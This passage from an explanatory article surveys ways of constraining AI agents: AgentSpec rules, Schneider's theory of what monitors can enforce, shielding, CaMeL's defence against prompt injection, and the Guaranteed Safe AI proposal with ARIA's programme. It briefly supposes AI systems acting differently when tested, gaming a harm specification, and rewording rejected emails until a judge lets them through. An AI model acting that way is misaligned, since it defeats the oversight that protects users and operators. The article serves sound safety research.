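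Most of the difficulty in writing a rule is in choosing its condition. A function that looks for the word "delete" will miss a command that overwrites every customer's name with a blank. A safer condition is `!is_read_only` (`!` means "not"). The rule then stops every command that the function doesn't recognise as a read, so an unfamiliar command causes an unnecessary stop rather than lost records.

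As with SARA shield, the rule still applies when the company changes models, but it covers only calls that pass through the framework where AgentSpec is installed.

### Tests on code, robots and driving

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They first wrote the rules by hand, then had OpenAI's o1 model write them.

| Agent | Risky cases | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
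|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 750 instructions of 25 kinds | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run | Caught 87% |
| Simulated household robot | 250 tasks | Prevented every hazardous task | Caught 71% or 96% |
| Driving software | 8 scenarios | Prevented all 8 violations | Prevented 5 |

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90 per cent of unsafe code. It flagged 333 of the 422 programs (79 per cent), but the share rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the requested fault. The team judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work. It also provides no evidence about rules against deletion, because the agent ran no code for any of the 30 instructions to delete sensitive files.

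The robot results are more informative because the test included safe tasks. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks, depending on the category. The rules reduced this to zero in every category, while success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule, which allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet, covered 96 of the hazardous scenarios.

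The team took the driving rules from earlier work on the same eight scenarios, so the perfect score shows that AgentSpec can express those rules, but not that they would work in unfamiliar traffic. Checking a condition took less than 3 milliseconds, while the code agent took an average of 25 seconds per task.

The rules written by o1 were often too narrow or too broad. Some protected only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Another rule banned all pouring, even to water a plant. The paper reports that o1's rules stopped 95.56 per cent of the hazardous robot tasks, but also gives a recall of 70.96 per cent. Recall normally means the share of hazardous cases caught, so the two figures conflict.

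*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared AgentSpec with the researchers' own system, Agent-C, on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Many of the rules concerned the sequence of actions, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. Agent-C checks each proposed tool call against the full history and the shop's data, for example to confirm that the order belongs to that customer. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another.

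Agents using open-weight models followed the rules in 38 per cent of cases without protection, 82 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C. Agent-C also raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed within the rules from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. A rival team ran the comparison, and AgentSpec's score depends partly on how well that team wrote the AgentSpec rules. Still, the result shows that a rule language can work well on its developers' own tests and miss almost a fifth of cases elsewhere.

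### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are impossible to enforce by checking actions, however well someone writes them. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program's steps and can halt it before the next one. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation is visible at some finite point. If P is the set of permitted runs and σ is a run outside it, there must be a step i such that

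σ[..i]τ is outside P for every continuation τ,

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run. After step i, nothing the program does can put things right.

"Never delete a record" is a safety property because the first deletion breaks it permanently. The monitor can enforce it by halting the agent just before that deletion. "Eventually answer every customer" is not a safety property, because no finite run proves a violation. An agent that has ignored a customer for 1,000 steps might still answer at step 1,001. The monitor can't enforce this rule by halting the agent, since the customer would then never get an answer.

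A deadline lets a monitor detect when a rule has been broken, but does not always let it enforce the rule. A monitor cannot enforce "answer within 24 hours", because it cannot stop time from passing. It can enforce "never take more than 20 steps without answering" by halting the agent after the twentieth step, but then the customer gets no answer.

A monitor can permit or forbid an action based on what the program did earlier. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton for this rule, a diagram of states and permitted steps, has two states. The monitor starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state has no permitted step for sending, so the monitor halts any program that tries to send a message after reading a file.

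This rule is stricter than a ban on leaking the file's contents, but no such monitor can enforce that ban exactly. An email reveals a salary if a different salary would have led to a different email. The monitor observes only one run, so it cannot compare that run with ones in which the salary was different.

Schneider's result also assumes that the program cannot alter the monitor and that the monitor observes every route to the forbidden action. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule has to cover them all. *ActPlane* (2026) addresses this problem by enforcing rules in the operating system, underneath the agent's tools. One such rule blocks an agent from committing code until the project's tests have passed.

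*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's analysis to agents that use tools. For example, a monitor could enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment if it could hold each payment back until the confirmation arrived. A monitor that has to allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce this rule, because the agent may never send the confirmation and nobody can retract the payment.

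### Removing actions that lead to a trap

Blocking the action that breaks a rule can be too late, as it was for the arm on the rail that could no longer brake in time. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, solve this with a shield that also blocks actions that could lead to an unavoidable violation. Their method applies to machines and software that choose from a fixed list of actions, whereas control barrier functions suit continuous motion.

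One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A program builds the shield in five steps:

1. It translates the rules into an automaton that tracks the valve's recent settings and whether anything has broken a rule.
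2. It combines this with a second automaton, which describes how the water level can change.
3. It treats the result as a game with 602 states. The controller chooses the valve setting, the environment chooses the flow, and the controller loses if a rule is broken.
4. It finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. These states form an invariant set.
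5. In each of these states, it removes every action that could lead out of the set.

Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the tank holds 96 litres. Opening the valve seems harmless, since one second later the level is at most 98. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 102. Opening is safe only if the level plus 6 litres stays below 100, so in whole litres the limit is 93. Similarly, closing the valve can cost 3 litres before it may open again, so the tank must hold at least 4. The same reasoning gives the full shield for a valve that is free to change:

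| Valve now | Level | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 litre | Open |
| Closed | 2 to 93 litres | Open or stay closed |
| Closed | 94 to 99 litres | Stay closed |
| Open | 1 to 3 litres | Stay open |
| Open | 4 to 97 litres | Close or stay open |
| Open | 98 to 99 litres | Close |

Within these limits, a learned controller can look for the settings that use the least energy. The shield can either give the controller a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the controller chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield removes an action only if the environment, as modelled, could then force a violation.

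"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" tested shields, which prevent a learning agent from taking actions that would break a given rule, on four kinds of simulated task. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured squares without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, where the robot could stay for at most two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots broke the rules. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering its score. In a simulated water tank, controllers with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Computing each shield for the grids, car and tank took at most two seconds.

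Shielding therefore did little harm to performance in these tests, and often sped up learning because the controller tried fewer bad actions. The main drawback is that someone has to model the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically, but for grid worlds that are themselves computer programs, and nobody has a comparable model of a company's customers, suppliers and staff.

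Some of AgentSpec's developers have tried prediction instead. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour to estimate whether a violation is coming. The monitor adds less than 50 milliseconds for household robots, but its forecasts can be wrong.

### Limiting permissions and data in advance

The company could also give the records agent a database account that cannot delete anything. The database would then reject every deletion, however the agent phrased it, and nobody would have to write `is_delete_command`. But the agent also could not make deletions that a manager had approved.

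Some systems adapt an agent's permissions to each task. In *Trident* (2026), an administrator sets the outer limits for all tasks, such as paying at most $5,000 to an approved supplier, and a language model then writes narrower limits based on the user's request. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a similar method, which fixes the permissions before the agent reads any outside content that might influence them.

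Permissions alone do not control where data goes. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an agent with permission to send email can put sensitive data in an email that looks ordinary. Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to address this problem and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a document or message. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other reads emails and documents but cannot call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the company's policies.

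Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. The first model writes a program with three steps: read the chat, extract the address and send the message. Text in the chat cannot add a step, but it could supply a false address. Because the interpreter has labelled the address as untrusted, a policy can block messages to untrusted addresses. That policy would block the message even if the address were genuine.

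Such refusals are the main drawback. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. The paper's own system, which has computer-checked security proofs, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that protecting each agent separately does not necessarily protect a group of agents that delegate tasks to one another. Their extension keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data apart when agents communicate. It also reduces the number of completed tasks, though less with stronger models.

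### Checking the whole plan first

Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT as an extension of CaMeL. Because CaMeL's first model writes a complete program, CaMeLoT can check every path through that program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to test them against rules written in temporal logic. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the first model a description of that path and prompts it for a new plan.

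This makes it possible to check some "eventually" rules, because Schneider's limit applies to monitors that see only the steps taken so far. For an agent that investigates computer security alerts, one rule was

AG(create ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate)).

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The rule requires every plan that opens a ticket to close it or pass it on. A similar rule could require every plan for answering a customer to include a reply. The check proves only that the plan contains the reply, so the customer may still wait if the email server fails or CaMeL stops the program halfway.

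In one experiment, the team wrote seven rules for the security agent and a plan to break each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the result shows a difference in scope rather than in general reliability. CaMeLoT could also check 22 of 28 existing CaMeL policies in advance. The other six depended on facts known only while the agent is running, such as who can currently open a file.

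The team also ran both systems on 97 ordinary tasks without attacks. CaMeLoT completed 51 and CaMeL 49. Both blocked the same 17 tasks, and both allowed another 22 in which the plan did not do what the user wanted. The language model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is fairly small, and the team expects stronger models to plan better.

### Small steps and rules about meaning

Individually acceptable actions can add up to harm. If a company limits each payment to $5,000, ten payments of $4,000 to the same supplier all pass. Ray describes a rule that keeps a running total s for each recipient and day, and allows a payment v only if

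s + v ≤ c,

where c is the daily cap. With a cap of $5,000, the first payment passes and the second fails. This is still a safety property, but the monitor needs a memory and a clock that the agent cannot change.

Other combinations of actions are harder to foresee. *ToolGuardian* (2026) includes tests in which each action looks plausible but the whole sequence is unsafe, and concludes that accurate enforcement requires rules about combinations and about the task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that rules about history rely on records of past events, which an attacker may be able to write to.

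Rules about meaning are harder to enforce. A program can reliably check whether an email's recipient is on an approved list, but deciding whether the email contains personal information requires interpretation. The monitor therefore needs a judge, usually another learned model, that can make mistakes. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 emails a day, ten of which contain personal information. A judge that misses 5 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest will block 99 harmless emails a day and let through one containing personal information every two days on average.

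Ray proves that no combination of judges using the same information can beat the best possible trade-off between misses and false alarms for that information. The figures also assume one attempt per email. An agent that rewrites rejected emails gets more chances to pass, as with the runtime monitors for aircraft.

### Missing rules and actions nobody can undo

AgentSpec allows anything that no rule forbids, so if a rule is forgotten, the agent can do what that rule would have prevented. Companies often have written policies that a language model can translate into rules, but the rules need checking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automatically compiled an airline's and a shop's written policies into rules for tool calls. Its checks repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the airline's rules and 13 per cent of the shop's. Some rules blocked the tool that the agent needed to meet their conditions.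 Others referred to information that the tool did not receive.

Such checks find rules that cannot work, but not missing rules. Permitting only listed actions, as Trident does, is safer because an omission then leads to a refusal. Users will complain to the company about refusals, whereas it may discover a missing prohibition only after damage is done.

Mistakes matter most when nobody can reverse them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which developers can always restore to an earlier point, from the outside world, which they can only partly restore. Even halting an agent is not always safe. If it stops after cancelling an order but before refunding the customer, someone has to issue the refund or reinstate the order. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order after a failure.

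Few systems can undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found some way of undoing changes in only 27 of 435 works, and undoing effects outside the system was rarer still. Tools also rarely come with instructions for reversing their effects. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool "read-only" or "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these labels do not specify how to undo an action, who may do so, what it would cost or how long it remains possible.

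The company can make deletion reversible by having its database move deleted records to an archive for 30 days. If the monitor wrongly allows a deletion, staff can restore the record. An email that discloses the same record to a stranger cannot be reversed this way, so the company has more reason to require human approval for outgoing email than for deletions.

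## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A rule in AgentSpec can stop a command before it runs, but it does not predict the command's consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking those as well. An AI system's output would take effect only after a separate program had used a mathematical model of the world to show that the risk of harm was below a stated limit. Dalrymple and Skalse's 15 co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex.

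Dalrymple and colleagues argue that advanced AI may soon be as safety-critical as a nuclear power plant, and that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in it. A capable system might, for example, recognise a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge engineers calculate safety margins and don't prove that a bridge will stand, so the comparison is a better argument for modelling than for proof.

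### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Given the current state and an action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It uses a set rather than a single distribution because nobody knows the probabilities of some events, such as what people will do, so the model can give only a range for them.

The specification defines acceptable effects and turns them into a number. If π is the AI system's policy, m the world model and ψ the specification, then ψ(π, m) is a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of a blackout that the model allows. The verifier calculates or bounds this number. Approval might require

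ψ(π, m) ≤ 10⁻⁶.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide what counts as acceptable risk. The policy can stay opaque, since the verifier needs to establish only what its outputs would do in the world model. An operator can verify a policy for a limited period, such as the next day, and switch to a backup if the next verification fails. During operation, a monitor compares events with the world model's predictions and hands over to the backup if they differ, much as the X-62A's safety trips do.

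### How the proposal grades each part

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part separately, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
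| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules with learned components for human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
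| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Rules written by AI, with every part audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known figure for how much remains unchecked |
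| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level in one part cannot make up for a low level in another. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, used a level 9 verifier but had no model of how the aircraft move, so they could not rule out collisions.

One system can also mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest precise models for equipment such as sensors, and looser ones for people.

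### Harm on an electricity grid

Suppose a learned controller decides every five minutes how much power each station and battery on a national grid should supply. If demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz. Suppose also that automatic equipment starts cutting off customers at 49 hertz. The specification could then count any frequency below 49 hertz as harm, along with overloaded lines and hospitals without power.

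Deliberate cuts are harder to classify, because cutting off one district may save the rest of the country. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues define an action as harmful if its outcome is worse than a chosen default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose full supply has a value of 1, an hour without power in one district 0.9 and a national blackout 0, and the default is 1. If the controller cuts off a district for an hour, the cut is harmful if an idle battery could have covered the shortage, but not if the only alternative was a blackout. If the default is 0.9, perhaps because the country has agreed to ration power, the cut is not harmful even with the idle battery. Someone has to choose these values, and the choice can change whether the cut counts as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

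### What the grid's certificate would state

The world model has to cover the power stations, lines and batteries, how often they fail, the weather and the demand for electricity. It also has to cover how the controller affects demand, since a low price at night may prompt people to charge their cars. The model can use measured frequencies for equipment failures and a range for people's behaviour, such as "demand never jumps by more than 1 gigawatt within a second".

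The certificate would then state that, if the world behaves as the model allows, the chance of the frequency falling below 49 hertz in the next 24 hours is at most one in a million. The chance in the real world could be higher, because the model might be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

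(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A day has 288 five-minute steps, so even if ε is one in a million, the chance that the model fails at some point is about 1 in 3,500 per day, or 10 per cent per year. A model failure need not cause a blackout, but the certificate doesn't apply while it lasts. Since the certified risk is one in a million per day, almost all of the total risk comes from possible model errors.

Good records would not settle the matter either. If demand stayed within the model's range for ten years, engineers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that ε is below about three in a million. That bound still allows up to a 26 per cent chance of a model failure in the following year. The calculation also assumes the next year will resemble the last ten.

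### When demand leaves the model

Suppose half a million car chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, receive the same price signal and switch on together. Demand jumps by 3.5 gigawatts, although the model allowed only 1. The frequency f then falls at a rate of

fP/(2E),

where P is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators, here 150 gigajoules. For each missing gigawatt, the frequency falls by about 0.17 hertz per second.

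The grid has 1 gigawatt of batteries that respond after one second, which is enough for any jump in demand the model allows. After the chargers switch on, the frequency drops by 0.58 hertz in the first second. The batteries then supply 1 gigawatt, leaving a shortfall of 2.5 gigawatts, and the frequency falls to 49 hertz about two seconds after the jump. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't protect customers here because it covers only the jumps the model allows.

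A monitor could detect the jump immediately, but the learned controller would not act again for up to five minutes, so automatic equipment would have to cut off enough customers to save the rest of the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this in their self-driving car example, where the backup has to meet a smaller set of core safety rules under weaker assumptions. On the grid, the core rule might permit local cuts but forbid a national blackout.

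The engineers could instead widen the model's range to include jumps of 3.5 gigawatts. The grid would then need another 2.5 gigawatts of batteries on standby to get the same certificate. If the model allowed jumps of any size, no amount of reserve would be enough, and the verifier would reject every controller.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most direct attempt to put the proposal into practice is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to build the AI systems, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade other countries to require a mathematical "gatekeeper" for powerful AI.

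In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, which made a special team to develop the necessary abilities less valuable. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*.

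Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build verified software and infrastructure. The grid is now one of several possible later applications.

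| Part | Work reported so far | Still a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 funded projects | A common language for models, specifications and proofs |
| Software tools | ARIA is building and testing a toolkit | Open-source infrastructure for large numbers of AI agents |
| Physical applications | Interviews with over 80 people in drug supply, and models of their processes | Use by industrial partners |
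| Cybersecurity | Eight projects selected, with £22 million | Proofs about widely used software and hardware |

Most of the reported work is preparation. The drug-supply project, run by the start-up HASH, has gone furthest of the physical applications that ARIA describes, but it has not yet shown that a certificate prevents harm. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on applications. ARIA is letting those teams finish, but it has not reported any grid, vehicle or other physical system operating under a certified limit on harm.

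The cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices, should provide clearer evidence. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) describes a call that offered each defending team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a separate team £2 million to £3 million to attack what the defenders built. These attacks would test whether the specifications and models left anything out, which the proofs cannot show.

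### Can a proof apply to the physical world?

Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had formally checked the software for internal faults, but they had no proof about the landing itself. One analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions to software. No self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Dickson expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

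Ammann's best reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. If the range of outcomes the model allows includes everything that happens in reality, a proof about the model also holds in reality. Agustín Martínez Suñe, now ARIA's science and technology lead for the programme, objects that Dickson wrongly describes the proposal as guaranteeing a failure rate of zero, when it guarantees a limit on the probability of harm.

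SARA shield supports Ammann's reply in one narrow setting, because the robot arm kept most of its performance under the range of human movement the shield assumes. But it also illustrates Dickson's point, because a hand can move faster than the shield assumes.

People disagree about how many settings allow a range that is both true and narrow enough to be useful. One commenter on Ammann's article called the idea that such models are feasible "risible". Another asked how anyone could put safe limits on human psychology, for example to stop an AI system from manipulating people. Neither objection has a general answer. A grid engineer can use meters and equipment capacity to put a limit on total demand, but nobody has a comparable limit on which sentences might persuade someone to do something dangerous.

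In a response to Dickson, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, gives a different reply. He says engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be verifiable. On the grid, they could make each charger wait a random time before switching on. If the delays are spread evenly over ten minutes, demand from the half-million chargers rises by about 6 megawatts per second, well within the model's original range. This works better than modelling every driver, provided the chargers follow the rule.

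### Measuring the starting point

Even a perfect model needs data on the current state of the world. Dickson gives the example of predicting what a new virus would do to a person. A Google project needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a complete map of a body is a long way off. In 2022 a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered only 20 minutes of the cell's life.

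Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data. This is convincing for the grid, because the controller doesn't need to know which kettles are on. If meters give total demand to within half a gigawatt, the verifier can check that whole range.

The reply is weaker for the virus. Small differences between people can decide whether an infection is harmless or fatal, so a range that covers everyone might include both outcomes for nearly every virus. The verifier would then have to reject harmless research along with dangerous work.

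### Can anyone specify harm?

Harm may also be too vague to specify. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so even a rule against misinformation is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that simple substitutes for harm can fail when a capable system optimises for them. If the grid's specification counted only the customers cut off, a controller could satisfy it by cutting off one hospital instead of two houses.

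The proponents' strongest answer is to specify something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain known pathogens. The specification for the synthesisers can be a list of forbidden sequences, which does not require a simulated human body. One reply to Dickson's article complains that it attacks a much more ambitious aim, proving that no DNA sequence could ever harm anyone.

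But a narrow rule leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee. The synthesiser could still make a dangerous pathogen that is not on the list. Permitting only listed sequences would be safer but would also block useful new ones. Another commenter gives a software example. Programmers can prove that their own program behaves as intended, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database server, they would need a description of every such fault.

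Narrow rules also do less to address the dangers that motivated the proposal. A grid controller that satisfies its specification might still leak data or manipulate its operators if the model covers only electricity. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other AI safety work, and expects restricted systems to lose commercially to generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers could reuse the same models and specifications for each new AI system, which would lower the cost per system.

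### Are proofs about useful models out of reach?

A model detailed enough to be useful may be too complex to prove much about. Ammann accepts that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and proposes training a second network to serve as a certificate. This network could learn a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function is hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier and doesn't require trusting the network that produced it.

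Guarantees that cover less time are also easier to prove. With a reliable backup, the verifier only has to show that the grid will remain recoverable until the next decision. The backup needs its own proof, but this may be easier because the backup can use simple, wasteful actions, such as running extra power stations.

It is also hard to know whether a proof describes the actual machine. Dickson notes that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a DNA synthesiser's wiring matches the wiring described in its proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that reveals tampering, starting with simple verified sensors and processors. Ammann's revised plan still lists the link between a proof and the real system as an open problem.

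### What became cheaper in 2026

Until recently, proofs about real software needed years of expert work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). Verifying it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The total reported in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) works out to about 1.5 million lines per library, or seven times the length of the seL4 proof.

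The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs show that programs do not crash, break memory-safety rules or fail their built-in checks. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank page could therefore still pass. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled processor and operating system. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't give a reliable cost ratio, but proving these properties for 123 libraries would have been impractical for human experts.

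AI can also handle much deeper proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. As Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains, a small proof checker rejects any invalid step, so the AI can try again. Nobody therefore has to read all 13 million lines or trust Claude.

These results greatly weaken the objection that proofs take too much expert labour. They also count against Dickson's forecast that AI would give major help with serious threats only once it was far beyond human level. Software faults that attackers can exploit are a serious threat, and AI is already helping to prove that software is free of them. But Dickson did expect AI to help with theorem proving, and considered modelling and specification the harder problems.

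The results barely address the objections about the physical world. Claude's proofs rely on a model of a processor whose designers have written down what each instruction does. Nobody has such a description of electricity demand, viruses or human behaviour. AI can help to write models of them, but no checker can reject a false model the way a proof checker rejects an invalid proof. Engineers have to compare the model with the world, and rare errors take years to appear.

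Easier proof would do little to reduce the risk in the grid example. Suppose AI made it possible to prove a risk of one in a billion per day instead of one in a million. If the model still had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the upper limit on the total risk would fall only from 2.89 to 2.88 in 10,000 per day.

Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that draw reviewers' attention to hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Before the chargers caused a jump in demand of more than 1 gigawatt, such a tool would have to lead a grid engineer to ask whether one was possible.
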